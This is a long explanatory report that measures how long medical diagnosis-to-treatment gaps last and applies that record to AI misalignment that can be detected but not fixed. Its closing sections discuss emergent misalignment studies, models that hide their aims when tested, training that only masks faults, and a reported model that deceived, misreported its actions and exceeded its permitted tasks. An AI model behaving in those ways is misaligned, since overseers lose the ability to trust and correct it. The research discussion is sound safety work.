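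Researchers are testing a vaccine for people with Lynch syndrome. Lynch tumours share many abnormal proteins because the same kinds of copying error recur in them, so a vaccine can prepare the immune system before any tumour exists. In a trial of 45 healthy carriers, one such vaccine, Nous-209, produced an immune response in everyone whose blood the researchers could analyse. The results, presented in 2025, do not yet show that the vaccine prevents cancer.

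The most advanced trial for BRCA1 carriers, BRCA-P, is testing denosumab, an injection that doctors already use against bone loss. Denosumab blocks RANK ligand, a signal through which the hormone progesterone makes breast cells multiply. In 2016, Geoffrey Lindeman, Jane Visvader and colleagues in Melbourne found that the cells from which BRCA1 tumours probably arise respond strongly to this signal, and that blocking it delayed tumours in mice. If the drug works, it could give women an alternative to surveillance or the removal of both healthy breasts, which Breast Cancer Trials, the Australian group involved in the study, describes as their present options.

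Participants receive denosumab or a placebo every six months for up to five years, and neither they nor their doctors know which. Recruitment in Britain closed at the end of 2024, according to Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at denosumab and the risk of breast cancer*. The ISRCTN registry entry, *Study to determine the preventive effect of denosumab on breast cancer* (2022), shows that the trial was still running in March 2026. An American registry entry, *Studying the Effect of Denosumab on Preventing Breast Cancer in Women*, lists July 2027 as the expected date for the main results.

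The trial may be too small to give a clear answer. The organisers planned to recruit almost 3,000 women, but only 364 joined. About 2.2 percent of BRCA1 carriers develop breast cancer each year, so 182 women on placebo would have roughly 20 cancers if all of them stayed in the trial for five years. If denosumab halved the risk, the denosumab group would have about ten. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so the trial could fail to show a benefit even if the drug worked that well.

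## How long gaps last across many diseases, and what closed the short ones

About 95 percent of rare diseases have no approved treatment, so most gaps are still open. When researchers did find a drug, it typically took them 22 to 36 years, depending mainly on which discovery you count from. Short gaps were usually short because the treatment, or the method for making it, already existed when researchers learned the cause.

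### From discovery to approved drug

In *From target discovery to clinical drug development with human genetics*, Trajanoska, Bhérer and colleagues (2023) looked for non-cancer drugs that came out of genetic research. They found 40 discoveries about inherited genes that led to a new drug target and then an approved treatment, 36 for rare conditions and 4 for common ones. The median time from discovery to approval was 25 years. Finding the gene for an inherited disease usually makes a test possible almost at once, so this figure approximates the gap between diagnosis and treatment.

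The count has limits. Vincent Mooser, the senior researcher, acknowledges in McGill University's *human genetics streamlining drug discovery and development* that companies keep much of the history private and that it is hard to confirm whether genetics drove a particular discovery. The count also covers only approved drugs, so it misses treatments such as the PKU diet.

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, started the clock much earlier. They took 138 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2014, counted the scientific papers about each drug's target, and fitted a curve to the running total:

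log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N is the number of papers published by year t, L is the number at which the total would level off, r is the speed of growth and t₀ is the midpoint. On a logarithmic scale the curve is S-shaped. Research "initiation" is the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply, 1.32/r years before the midpoint. The target counts as "established" 1.32/r years after the midpoint, when growth slows most sharply.

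The formula puts initiation very early, when log N has reached only 21 percent of its final value. If a target eventually attracts 10,000 papers, initiation comes at about seven papers, and the target becomes established at about 1,400.

The curve fitted the targets of 102 drugs, with a median initiation date of 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to an established target, about 29 years to the first human trial and 36 years to approval. For cystic fibrosis, the initiation date was 1976, thirteen years before anyone found the gene.

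The median time in trials was another 8 years, and 29 plus 8 is 37, not 36. Medians need not add up, because the drug in the middle of one list may not be in the middle of another. Suppose three drugs take 20, 29 and 31 years to reach trials, then spend 8, 4 and 12 years in them. The medians are 29 and 8, which add up to 37, but the totals are 28, 33 and 43, with a median of 33.

McNamee and colleagues cite two earlier studies that started counting from a later point. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson found that 21 important drugs approved between 1965 and 1992 took an average of 25 years to get from the key discovery to the market. Jörg Eder and colleagues found a median of 22 years for first-of-their-kind drugs approved between 1999 and 2013, counting from the paper that described the target or the first promising compound.

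For drugs that appeared in both studies, McNamee's start dates were on average 12 years earlier than Eder's. That accounts for most of the difference between McNamee's 36 years and Eder's 22, so the two studies largely agree about how fast research moves.

Most of the delay comes before the first human trial. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 8.3 years from first trial to approval for 405 drugs approved between 2010 and 2020. Drugs given accelerated approval took about three years less, while drugs for rare diseases took about a year and a half longer than others, perhaps because patients are hard to find. Faster trials and approvals can therefore shorten only about the last quarter of a 36-year wait.

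### The gaps these counts leave out

All of these counts start with successful drugs, so they leave out every disease that still has none. *Moving away from one disease at a time* (Lekstrom-Himes, Brooks and colleagues) puts the number of rare diseases at up to 7,000. The FDA granted an average of 87 approvals a year for rare-disease drugs between 2017 and 2021. Three times that rate would produce about 5,200 approvals in 20 years, too few for 7,000 diseases even if every approval were for a different one.

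In 2014, the US National Institutes of Health made a much bleaker estimate that treating all 7,000 diseases would take 1,000 years at the pace of the time, according to Endpoints News' *'This is not a science problem anymore'*. That implies only seven newly treatable diseases a year, probably so far below 87 because many new drugs are for diseases that already have one.

To see how much open gaps can change a median, suppose there are ten diseases and only five have a treatment by 2026.

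| Disease | Test | Treatment | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1980 | 1990 | 10 |
| B | 1985 | 2000 | 15 |
| C | 1988 | 2008 | 20 |
| D | 1990 | 2015 | 25 |
| E | 1992 | 2022 | 30 |
| F | 2014 | None | 12, open |
| G | 2008 | None | 18, open |
| H | 1990 | None | 36, open |
| I | 1984 | None | 42, open |
| J | 1980 | None | 46, open |

The median of the five closed gaps is 20 years. To include the open ones, we can use the method that statisticians use in drug trials when some patients are still alive at the end. It works through the lengths at which gaps closed and calculates the share still open after each:

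1. At 10 years, one gap in ten closes, which leaves 90 percent open.
2. At 15 years, disease F no longer counts, because nobody knows what will happen to it after year 12. One of the remaining eight gaps closes, which leaves seven eighths of 90 percent, or 79 percent.
3. At 20 years, G no longer counts either. One of six closes, which leaves 66 percent.
4. At 25 years, one of five closes, which leaves 53 percent.
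5. At 30 years, one of four closes, which leaves 39 percent.

The share of gaps still open first falls below half at 30 years, so the median is 30 years, not 20. For real rare diseases, 95 percent of gaps are still open, so the share may never fall to half, in which case there is no median to report.

Many open gaps are young because researchers keep finding new disease genes, so we can't conclude that 95 percent of gaps will last for generations. For many rare diseases hardly anyone has looked for a treatment, so a long gap is not always evidence of a hard problem.

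Counting only successes also makes the gaps for recent discoveries look shorter than they typically are. A gene discovered in 2010 could appear in a 2023 count only if its drug arrived within 13 years, so the count leaves out slower projects that began in the same year.

### The four dates compared

The table gives the four dates for each disease, with open gaps counted to 2026. Drugs that only ease symptoms or complications don't count as partial benefit.

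| Disease or inherited risk | Cause | Test | Partial benefit | Control | Years from test to partial benefit | Years from test to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1882 | 1882 | 1948 | 1955 | 66 | 73 |
| Syphilis | 1905 | 1906 | 1910 | 1943 | 4 | 37 |
| PKU | 1953 | 1934 | 1953 | 1963 | 19 | 29 |
| Sickle cell disease | 1949 | 1949 | 1995 | 2023 | 46 | 74 |
| Cystic fibrosis | 1989 | 1959 | 2012 | 2019 | 53 | 60 |
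| HIV | 1984 | 1985 | 1987 | 1996 | 2 | 11 |
| Huntington's disease | 1993 | 1986 | Open | Open | 40+ | 40+ |
| Hepatitis C | 1989 | 1989 | 1989 | 2011 | Under 1 | 22 |
| TP53, many cancers | 1990 | 1990 | Open | Open | 36+ | 36+ |
| APC, colon cancer | 1991 | 1991 | Before test | Before test | 0 | 0 |
| RET, thyroid cancer | 1993 | 1993 | 1994 | 1994 | 1 | 1 |
| Lynch syndrome, colon cancer | 1993 | 1993 | 2000 | 2000 | 7 | 7 |
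| BRCA1/2, breast cancer | 1994–95 | 1996 | 1999 | 1999 | 3 | 3 |
| BRCA1/2, ovarian cancer | 1994–95 | 1996 | 2002 | 2002 | 6 | 6 |
| Spinal muscular atrophy | 1995 | 1995 | 2016 | 2019 | 21 | 24 |
| PCSK9, high cholesterol | 2003 | 2003 | Before test | 2015 | 0 | 12 |
| ODC1 disorder | 2018 | 2018 | 2019, one patient | Open | 1 | 8+ |
| CPS1 deficiency, one infant's variant | 2024 | 2024 | 2025, one patient | Open | Under 1 | 2+ |

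These diseases are not a random sample, so an average of the last column would mean little. Some dates are debatable. For RET, the gap in the table ends with the first operations, although good long-term results came only in 2005. The gap for cystic fibrosis is 60 years if counted from the first reliable test, but 30 if counted from the discovery of the gene.

The five shortest gaps to control were all in inherited cancer risks, for which doctors already had an operation or an examination. The two longest were in sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, whose causes researchers knew from the start.

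### Cystic fibrosis

Cystic fibrosis fills the lungs with thick mucus, and it once killed most patients in childhood. From 1959 doctors could diagnose it reliably by measuring the salt in sweat. In 1989 researchers found the gene responsible, which carries the instructions for CFTR, a channel that lets chloride out of cells. Many expected gene therapy to follow quickly. Trials began in 1993, but doctors could not get enough working copies of the gene into lung cells to help patients much.

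The drugs that succeeded act on the faulty protein instead. Researchers at the company Vertex screened more than 200,000 compounds on cells with faulty channels, looking for any that let more chloride through. This led to ivacaftor, which holds the channel open. The FDA approved it in 2012, but it suited only about 4 percent of patients at first, because in most people with cystic fibrosis the protein folds wrongly and rarely reaches the cell surface.

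A triple therapy approved in 2019 adds two drugs that help the protein fold. It suits about 90 percent of patients. In a trial of 403 patients, lung function after 24 weeks was 14 percentage points higher with the therapy than with placebo.

The last step was faster because Vertex and the FDA had learned how to test drugs for cystic fibrosis. Brown and colleagues report that elexacaftor, the new ingredient in the triple therapy, went from permission for human trials to approval in 1,043 days. Vertex's earlier drugs for the disease had each taken more than 2,000. Sweat tests also showed within weeks whether a drug was opening the channel, much as viral load tests showed whether HIV drugs were working.

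Patients' families paid for some of the early work. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, invested about $150 million in the search for treatments. *How one family gave a critical boost to gene therapy research* (Lupkin, 2026) describes a family that raised millions of dollars for research on Sanfilippo syndrome, an inherited disease that damages children's brains. The FDA approved a gene therapy for it in 2026. Money from families can start projects that companies would not, but such stories cannot show how often this leads to a treatment, because families whose projects failed get less attention.

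### Spinal muscular atrophy

Babies with the severe form of spinal muscular atrophy lose the nerve cells that control their muscles. Without treatment, most die or need a permanent ventilator by age two. In 1995 researchers found that patients lack a working copy of the gene SMN1. People also have a near-copy called SMN2, but cells usually skip a section when reading it, and most of the resulting protein breaks down.

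Nusinersen, a short synthetic strand like tominersen, makes cells include the missing section. The FDA approved it in December 2016, 21 years after the gene's discovery. In the main trial, 37 of 73 treated infants gained motor skills such as controlling their heads or sitting, compared with none of 37 infants who had a sham procedure.

Three differences help explain why nusinersen worked in spinal muscular atrophy when tominersen, the same kind of drug given by the same kind of injection, failed in Huntington's disease. Nusinersen supplies more of a protein that patients lack, while tominersen removes one they may partly need. Nusinersen has to reach nerve cells in the spinal cord, close to the injected fluid, while Huntington's does most damage deep in the brain. Severe spinal muscular atrophy also progresses so fast that a trial can show a benefit within months.

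Early treatment of spinal muscular atrophy works best. Doctors gave nusinersen to 25 babies who had positive genetic tests but no symptoms. By 2019 all 25 were alive without a permanent ventilator, and 22 could walk unaided. Regulators approved a one-time gene therapy that year. As in PKU, controlling the disease depends on finding babies before they fall ill. Lekstrom-Himes and colleagues call it a prime example of a disease that newborn screening can find with a genetic test.

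### Sickle cell disease

In 1949 Linus Pauling and colleagues showed that people with sickle cell disease have abnormal haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The abnormal form moved differently from normal haemoglobin in an electric field, so doctors could use this to tell patients from healthy carriers. The abnormal protein distorts red blood cells, which then block small vessels and cause severe pain. For decades after the discovery, doctors had no way to correct the protein.

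Babies with sickle cell disease are healthy at first because they still have fetal haemoglobin, a form made before birth that does not distort red cells. Hydroxyurea, an old cancer drug, raises fetal haemoglobin levels. In a 1995 trial, it nearly halved the number of painful crises.

In 2008 researchers showed that a gene called BCL11A turns fetal haemoglobin off. Four years later, others described CRISPR, a tool that can cut DNA at a chosen place. These discoveries made possible a treatment in which doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells and a laboratory edits them so that BCL11A no longer turns fetal haemoglobin off. The patient then has chemotherapy to clear the bone marrow and receives the edited cells. Of 31 patients followed for long enough, 29 went at least a year without a severe crisis.

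British and American regulators approved the treatment in late 2023, 74 years after Pauling's paper but only 11 years after the first description of the tool. Most people with sickle cell disease live in sub-Saharan Africa, where few can get it. Superinteressante's *Bebê com doença incurável recebe primeira terapia pessoal de edição de genes* gives the price in England as £1,651,000.

### PCSK9 and the advantage of existing drugs

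*PCSK9 Targeting in the Management of Hypercholesterolaemia* traces work on the PCSK9 gene to 2003, when researchers found that a mutation in it causes very high cholesterol and early heart disease. By 2015 the FDA had approved two drugs that block the protein the gene encodes. Geerts and Barrett (2019) call these 12 years "amazingly short" in *Neuronal Circuit-Based Computer Modeling as a Phenotypic Strategy for CNS R&D*.

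Some healthy people carry PCSK9 gene variants that do not work, and they have low cholesterol and little heart disease. This suggested that blocking the PCSK9 protein would be safe and would help. Companies already knew how to make antibodies that block a protein in the blood. They could also measure a drug's effect on cholesterol within weeks, and earlier trials of statins had shown that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks.

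The PCSK9 case is a poor guide to how long patients usually wait. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls it an outlier. Patients also had statins throughout the 12 years researchers took to add a better treatment, so the gap was not a period without any treatment.

A gap can be shorter still if the drug already exists. *Repurposing eflornithine to treat a patient with a rare ODC1 gain-of-function variant* (Rajasekaran, Bupp and colleagues, 2021) describes a girl with a previously unknown disorder. Her ODC1 gene made an overactive enzyme, and she had almost no hair and could not sit or stand. Eflornithine, a drug for sleeping sickness, blocks that enzyme. In 1996, other researchers made mice with a similar defect, and the drug reversed the animals' hair loss. The disease therefore had an animal model and a candidate drug 22 years before anyone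 described it in people.

Doctors started treating the girl 16 months after the first paper on the disorder. She had waited longer than that, just over three years, from her diagnosis at 19 months of age to treatment at 4 years and 8 months. Other patients, including children with cancer, had already taken the drug, so her doctors knew a safe dose.

Her hair began to grow within a month. After four months she could sit unsupported and feed herself with some help. The hair growth is good evidence that the drug worked, because she had been nearly bald since infancy. Her gains in movement are weaker evidence, because young children learn new skills anyway and there was no comparison patient.

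### An editing treatment for one infant

In 2024 doctors in Philadelphia diagnosed a newborn boy, KJ, with severe CPS1 deficiency. People with the disease cannot safely dispose of ammonia, which their bodies make when they break down protein. About half of those who fall ill as newborns die in early infancy, even with a low-protein diet, drugs, dialysis and sometimes a liver transplant, according to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*.

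KJ's doctors worked with several companies to make an editing treatment for one of his two faulty copies of the gene. *CRISPR Technology* reports that it was ready within six months of his birth. In that time, the team tested it in cells, mice and monkeys. *Superinteressante* adds that the FDA allowed its use within a week of the request and that most of the companies worked for free.

The team used an existing method, in which tiny fat particles carry messenger RNA to the liver with instructions for an editing enzyme. The enzyme changes a single DNA letter without cutting through both strands. The main new part was a short guide RNA that directs the enzyme to KJ's mutation. Researchers had spent years developing each component, so the six months cover only the last step from idea to treatment.

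KJ received three doses between February and April 2025. *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing* reports that after two doses he could eat more protein and needed half as much of the drug that removes waste nitrogen. He also got through viral infections without a dangerous rise in ammonia. A year after the first dose, Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026) said he was walking and talking but that the treatment "isn't a cure". One child's progress cannot show how often the method will work or how long the benefit will last.

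### Does knowing the cause help?

If knowing the cause makes treatment easier, drugs aimed at genes linked to a disease should succeed more often. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease. About 7 percent of the pairings had genetic support, meaning that variants in the target's gene affected the same disease or a very similar one. Pairings with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first human trial to the market as those without it.

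About one drug programme in ten succeeds overall. A ratio of 2.6 would then mean roughly 23 successes per 100 programmes with genetic support and 9 per 100 without it, so most drugs with genetic support still fail. The benefit was greatest in the later trials, which test whether a drug works. For genes known to cause single-gene diseases, the ratio was 3.7.

The data are rough. The Codon's *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* found that the database lists statins as successes for three nearly identical cholesterol disorders. The matching method treats melanoma and an adrenal tumour as similar enough for genetic evidence about one to support a drug for the other, but it does not match heart attacks with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes them. The study also does not account for whether the genetic evidence supports blocking a protein or boosting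 it.

Random errors of this kind usually make a real difference look smaller, so the true advantage could be larger than 2.6. But counting the same success several times could exaggerate the advantage. The Codon gives a statistical range of 2.3 to 3.0, which is too narrow because of this repeated counting.

A more serious limit is that most of the genetic evidence arrived after the drug programmes had started. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60 percent of drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had genetic support. But in some of its examples, such as two older kinds of diabetes drug, the genetics only confirmed a target that doctors were already using. The ratio therefore does not prove that choosing a target because of its genetics will raise the success rate by as much.

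The study also starts with drugs already in human trials, so it doesn't answer a newly diagnosed patient's question of whether a known gene will ever lead to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues started with the genes instead. Of 19 genes that cause rare inherited forms or related syndromes, four were targets of approved diabetes drugs, compared with three of 862 genes with weaker statistical links to the disease. Across all diseases, companies have tested drugs in people for 1.1 percent of the genetically supported pairings of a gene and a disease.

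Brain diseases have been especially difficult. Geerts and Barrett argue that choosing drugs by their molecular target has not raised the success rate for these diseases, because most involve many genes and circuits. They contrast this approach with haloperidol, a schizophrenia drug that chemists made in 1958 and tested by its effect on animal behaviour. Researchers did not identify the receptor it blocks until the 1970s.

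Geerts and Barrett also cited Alzheimer's disease, where hundreds of projects had failed since the last approved drug. That example is weaker now, because the FDA has fully approved two antibodies against the protein amyloid since 2023. But the antibodies slow the decline only modestly, and they came more than thirty years after research on rare inherited forms of the disease had implicated amyloid, which it had done by 1991.

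### The cause or the method?

Knowing the cause of a disease improves a drug's chances of success, but how long patients wait seems to depend more on the method of treatment. Sickle cell disease is the clearest example. Doctors knew which molecule was faulty from 1949, but they could not edit patients' cells until someone invented a tool to do it.

McNamee and colleagues found that none of the 102 drugs they studied won approval before research on its target had become "established". Drugs that entered human trials before that point spent an average of 11.5 years in development, compared with 8.5 years for those that entered later. The same group had earlier found that the first attempts at antibody drugs and gene therapies failed, and that successful ones entered trials only when the technology was nearly mature.

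However, the 2017 study included only drugs that succeeded, so it cannot show whether immature research causes failure. A promising drug also attracts papers about its target, which affects the maturity date estimated from the curve. The three-year difference is useful evidence that maturity speeds up trials, but it explains little of a 36-year wait.

A mature method is not enough to close a gap either. Nusinersen, an antisense drug, had already worked before Roche began its large trial of tominersen, a drug of the same kind, but the trial failed. Isoniazid existed long before anyone tried it against tuberculosis.

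Reusable methods could shorten many gaps at once. Lekstrom-Himes and colleagues propose developing treatments "one modality at a time", so that safety data on a delivery system or type of molecule can support treatments for many diseases. KJ's doctors are planning trials that include several patients with different mutations. In February 2026 the FDA set out how it might approve such personalised treatments when there is a plausible biological reason to expect them to work and there are too few patients for an ordinary trial.

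The fat particles that carried KJ's treatment go mainly to the liver, so the same method could help with other liver diseases fairly soon. It does little for brain diseases, where doctors still have trouble getting a treatment to the right cells.

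## What the medical record implies for AI misalignment that can be detected but not fixed

The medical cases suggest that developers will learn to detect some kinds of misalignment before they can repair them. The cases are a poor guide to how long that gap would last, because AI researchers can run experiments in hours that would take years in patients. A deceptive AI system might also behave well only while it is being watched, and medicine has no close parallel to this. One such gap may already exist. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had failed its safety tests, and it did not yet know what had caused the fault.

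### Two views of what a diagnosis is worth

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to examine AI models much as doctors examine patients. Training produces a model's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and the result is very hard to read. Interpretability research tries to make sense of it. Amodei hopes this research will lead to a kind of brain scan that reveals, for example, a tendency to lie or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor might order an MRI before and after prescribing a drug.

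He expected a reliable scan between 2030 and 2035. He also thought extremely capable systems could exist by 2026 or 2027, and worried that the scan would come too late.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that diagnosing misalignment would achieve little by itself. If developers look inside a moderately capable system and find that it is planning to kill people, they can refuse to run it. But they still don't know how to build a more capable system without such plans, and a less careful company may build a dangerous one two years later.

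Both men warn against training a model to pass the scan. Such training rewards any change that hides the fault from the scan as much as it rewards a real cure, and developers could not tell which had happened. Amodei would therefore keep the scan as an independent check and use it sparingly, because every adjustment based on its results makes it a little less independent.

Yudkowsky thinks that researchers could solve alignment if they had a century and could fail as often as they liked, and that the solution might look simple in hindsight. Isoniazid, the tuberculosis drug that went unrecognised for forty years, looked simple in hindsight too. He disagrees with the optimists mostly about how much time and how many attempts people will get.

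Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone needs a detailed scan. They point out that a real MRI shows which parts of the brain are active but cannot trace a thought. They also list promising interpretability methods that later disappointed, including one that was worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. They think developers can make models safer by measuring and adjusting broad patterns of internal activity, without a step-by-step account of how the model works.

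Medicine offers some evidence that a problem can be fixed before anyone understands how it does harm. Paul Ehrlich found a drug for syphilis without knowing how the bacterium damages the body. But his patients' sores visibly healed, which was good evidence that the drug worked. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of a repair in a model that may be hiding its aims. Looking inside the model may therefore matter more for checking a repair than for finding one.

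### Taking the comparison literally

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a clinical discipline for AI models, with its own anatomy, case reports and named syndromes. Jeong, who trained as a physician, says this is more than a metaphor, because doctors and AI engineers both have to assess and treat complex systems whose inner states they cannot see directly. He compares today's interpretability research to the work of Andreas Vesalius, whose detailed human anatomy, published in 1543, showed where the liver is but did not show doctors how to treat hepatitis.

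Jeong's own project has a gap between diagnosis and treatment. He has built a scanning tool that works on models with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are much smaller than the leading models. He calls his account of treatment "entirely theoretical".

That account sorts existing methods by how much of the model they change. Rewriting a model's instructions is like a lifestyle change, editing a few parameters is like a targeted drug, and retraining the whole model is like chemotherapy, which also affects healthy tissue. To look for side effects, Jeong compared three kinds of model before and after they were trained to follow instructions. One became more robust, one became more fragile and one did not change. All three answered the factual test question correctly afterwards, so an ordinary test would have missed the difference.

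His rules for diagnosis are less convincing for the most serious faults. He first diagnosed a disorder in a model called Mistral because it had done badly in a stress test, then decided this was premature. Under his revised rules, a fault that appears only in experiments is a "vulnerability", and it becomes a confirmed disorder only once it has caused harm in unrestricted use. This is reasonable for a habit of making up facts, but it would mean waiting for a disaster before diagnosing a hidden plan to escape human control.

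### The argument in three premises

The case for expecting a dangerous gap in AI has three premises:

1. Developers will be able to detect a kind of misalignment before they can repair it.
2. The time in between will be long compared with the pace at which new models appear.
3. People will go on using systems they know to be misaligned in the meantime.

If all three are true, people will use several generations of increasingly capable AI with known faults that nobody can fix. If the second is false, a short pause would be enough to find a fix. If the third is false, the faulty systems stay switched off, so the gap causes only delay.

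### Does detection come before repair?

In 16 of the 18 diseases and inherited risks compared earlier, the test came before any treatment was proven to help even partially. That count overstates the pattern, since most of those diseases are well known because they had such a gap. But the pattern arises because a fault is usually easier to find than to fix, which is also true of AI.

Emergent misalignment is a well-studied fault in AI. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes without warning the user. The model then also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

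Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They separated its internal activity into about 2.1 million patterns and checked which had become stronger after the bad training. One pattern, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, was more active in every misaligned model they examined. When they strengthened this "toxic persona" pattern, an aligned model became misaligned, and when they weakened it, misaligned models improved.

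The pattern also gave an early warning. It rose when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, whereas the usual test questions produced no misaligned answers until 25 to 75 percent were bad, depending on the subject. Spinal fluid gives a similar early sign in Huntington's disease.

For this fault, though, researchers found a repair almost as quickly as the test. Wang and colleagues retrained the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Retraining it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced them to 0.5 percent.

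The researchers had advantages that doctors rarely have. They had caused the fault themselves, with a short course of training, and they had a healthy copy of the same model for comparison. Wang and colleagues claim only that this particular kind of misalignment is easy to reverse.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, developed faults that no one intended. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model completed complex tasks better than earlier ones, and that OpenAI still had to find out why its behaviour had worsened.

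The table applies the report's four dates to these two faults and to one that so far worries researchers mainly in theory.

| Fault | Cause | Test | Partial repair | Reliable repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, induced on purpose | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | Open |
| Deception and overstepping in GPT-6.1 Astra | Not yet known | 2026 | Open | Open |
| An aim that a model conceals whenever it is tested | Not yet known | None that is reliable | Unknown | Unknown |

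In the bottom row, treatment comes before diagnosis, the reverse of the usual order in medicine. Developers already train models to behave well before releasing them, which is a treatment of sorts, but they cannot reliably check whether the training has removed a concealed aim. Doctors similarly prescribed rest for tuberculosis for half a century without testing whether it worked. The first premise is false in this case, but that does not make the situation safer, because people would be using a misaligned system without knowing it.

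There is some evidence that developers can find hidden faults. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team secretly planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. But those teams knew there was something to look for. In the same essay, he notes that researchers had found 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, out of perhaps a billion or more.

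### Medical gaps measured in AI models

McNamee and colleagues found that a new drug typically took 36 years, of which human trials took only about eight. An AI developer does not need such trials, but removing them would still leave about 28 years.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimated in 2026 that a new model takes the lead about every seven weeks. The table uses that rate to convert some medical intervals into the number of times a new model would take the lead.

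| Medical interval | Length | Changes of leading model |
|---|---|---|
| KJ's birth to his gene-editing treatment | 6 months | 4 |
| RET gene test to preventive thyroid surgery | 1 year | 7 |
| HIV test to AZT | 2 years | 15 |
| HIV test to combination therapy | 11 years | 82 |
| Hepatitis C test to the first direct-acting drugs | 22 years | 164 |
| Typical new drug, without human trials | 28 years | 209 |
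| Typical new drug, with human trials | 36 years | 268 |

Even a gap as short as the one between the HIV test and the first HIV drug would therefore outlast about 15 leading models. AI researchers would have to work 209 times as fast as drug researchers to fit 28 years of research into seven weeks, and 14 times as fast to fit it into two years.

That may be possible, because medical researchers often wait years to learn whether an idea works. Suppose the 28 years consisted of 14 two-year attempts. If each attempt took a week in AI, they would take 14 weeks in total, in which time the leading model would change twice. The second premise would then be effectively false.

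More attempts at a treatment help less when nobody has had the right idea. In sickle cell disease, the gene-editing tool used to treat it came 63 years after the discovery of the faulty molecule. It is hard to say whether misalignment needs a similar invention or only a better version of today's training.

Faster research could also make the problem arrive sooner, unlike research on HIV, which never made the virus evolve faster. If AI systems made repair research ten times as fast, the 28-year gap would shrink to 2.8 years. But if they also made new models appear ten times as fast, 209 models would still appear during the gap.

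The number of models matters only if new ones have faults that old repairs don't fix. A repair that worked on every later model would permanently close the gap between detection and repair. Researchers can test whether repairs carry over to later models.

### Do repairs carry over to new models?

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, trained four small models from different families on the same insecure code. For each one, Syed calculated the average internal activity after the bad training and subtracted the average from before it:

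v = μ(misaligned) − μ(aligned)

The difference, v, is a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. Measuring how far a model's activity lay along v separated misaligned from healthy states with 99.6 percent accuracy. Subtracting v while the model was running also served as a treatment, making the fault less common. In the model from the Llama family, the treatment reduced the number of ordinary questions that drew unwanted code from 83 of 115 to 32. The number was 4 before the bad training, so the treatment only partly reversed the fault.

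When Syed translated the direction from one family of models to another, it often reduced the fault there, but random directions of the same size worked about as well. The translated direction was therefore probably suppressing the fault just by disturbing the model. For now, an auditor would have to work out the direction again for every new family of models. That requires a copy of the model without the fault for comparison, which a developer might not have if the fault arose during the model's main training.

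Syed's measure of success was also a surrogate endpoint. Unwanted code is easy to count, but it isn't what people fear from misaligned AI. A treatment could remove the code and leave more serious behaviour unchanged, just as early AZT treatment raised CD4 counts without prolonging life.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI systems invent training methods and choose training data to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while keeping the model about as capable as before. The systems' best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvement carried over to a test the systems had not been optimizing for, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

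Giving the automated researchers ideas from experienced humans did not improve their results. If that finding holds up, the supply of human experts need not limit how quickly misalignment gets fixed.

This result is limited because public tests already existed for all ten failures. An automated researcher can try many methods quickly when a test scores each attempt, much as Ehrlich's team could try compounds on infected rabbits. No such test exists for a fault that nobody has described. Developers would also have to trust repair work done by AI systems that might share the fault.

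### Better trials, up to a point

Jeong points out that AI researchers can copy the model they are treating. They can treat one copy, leave an identical one alone and attribute any difference to the treatment. This would avoid two problems that doctors face. Doctors need large groups because people differ, and without a randomised control group they end up in disputes like the one over AMT-130.

However, even a perfect comparison on one model is like a trial with one patient, because the next model may respond differently. Jeong's results differed among three kinds of model.

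Even copies of the same model can respond differently to the same training, because training involves chance. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) gave ten copies of one model the same training, meant to keep them from adopting the persona of Adolf Hitler. It worked in nine of them under ordinary conditions. When the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the nine never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90 percent of the time. A developer who had tested only one copy could have concluded either that the training held up under that instruction or that it failed.

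### Repairs that leave the fault in place

Those ten models were part of a larger study of whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies. With each remedy, models gave few or no misaligned answers to standard questions, but misaligned answers returned when a question resembled the bad training data in some way.

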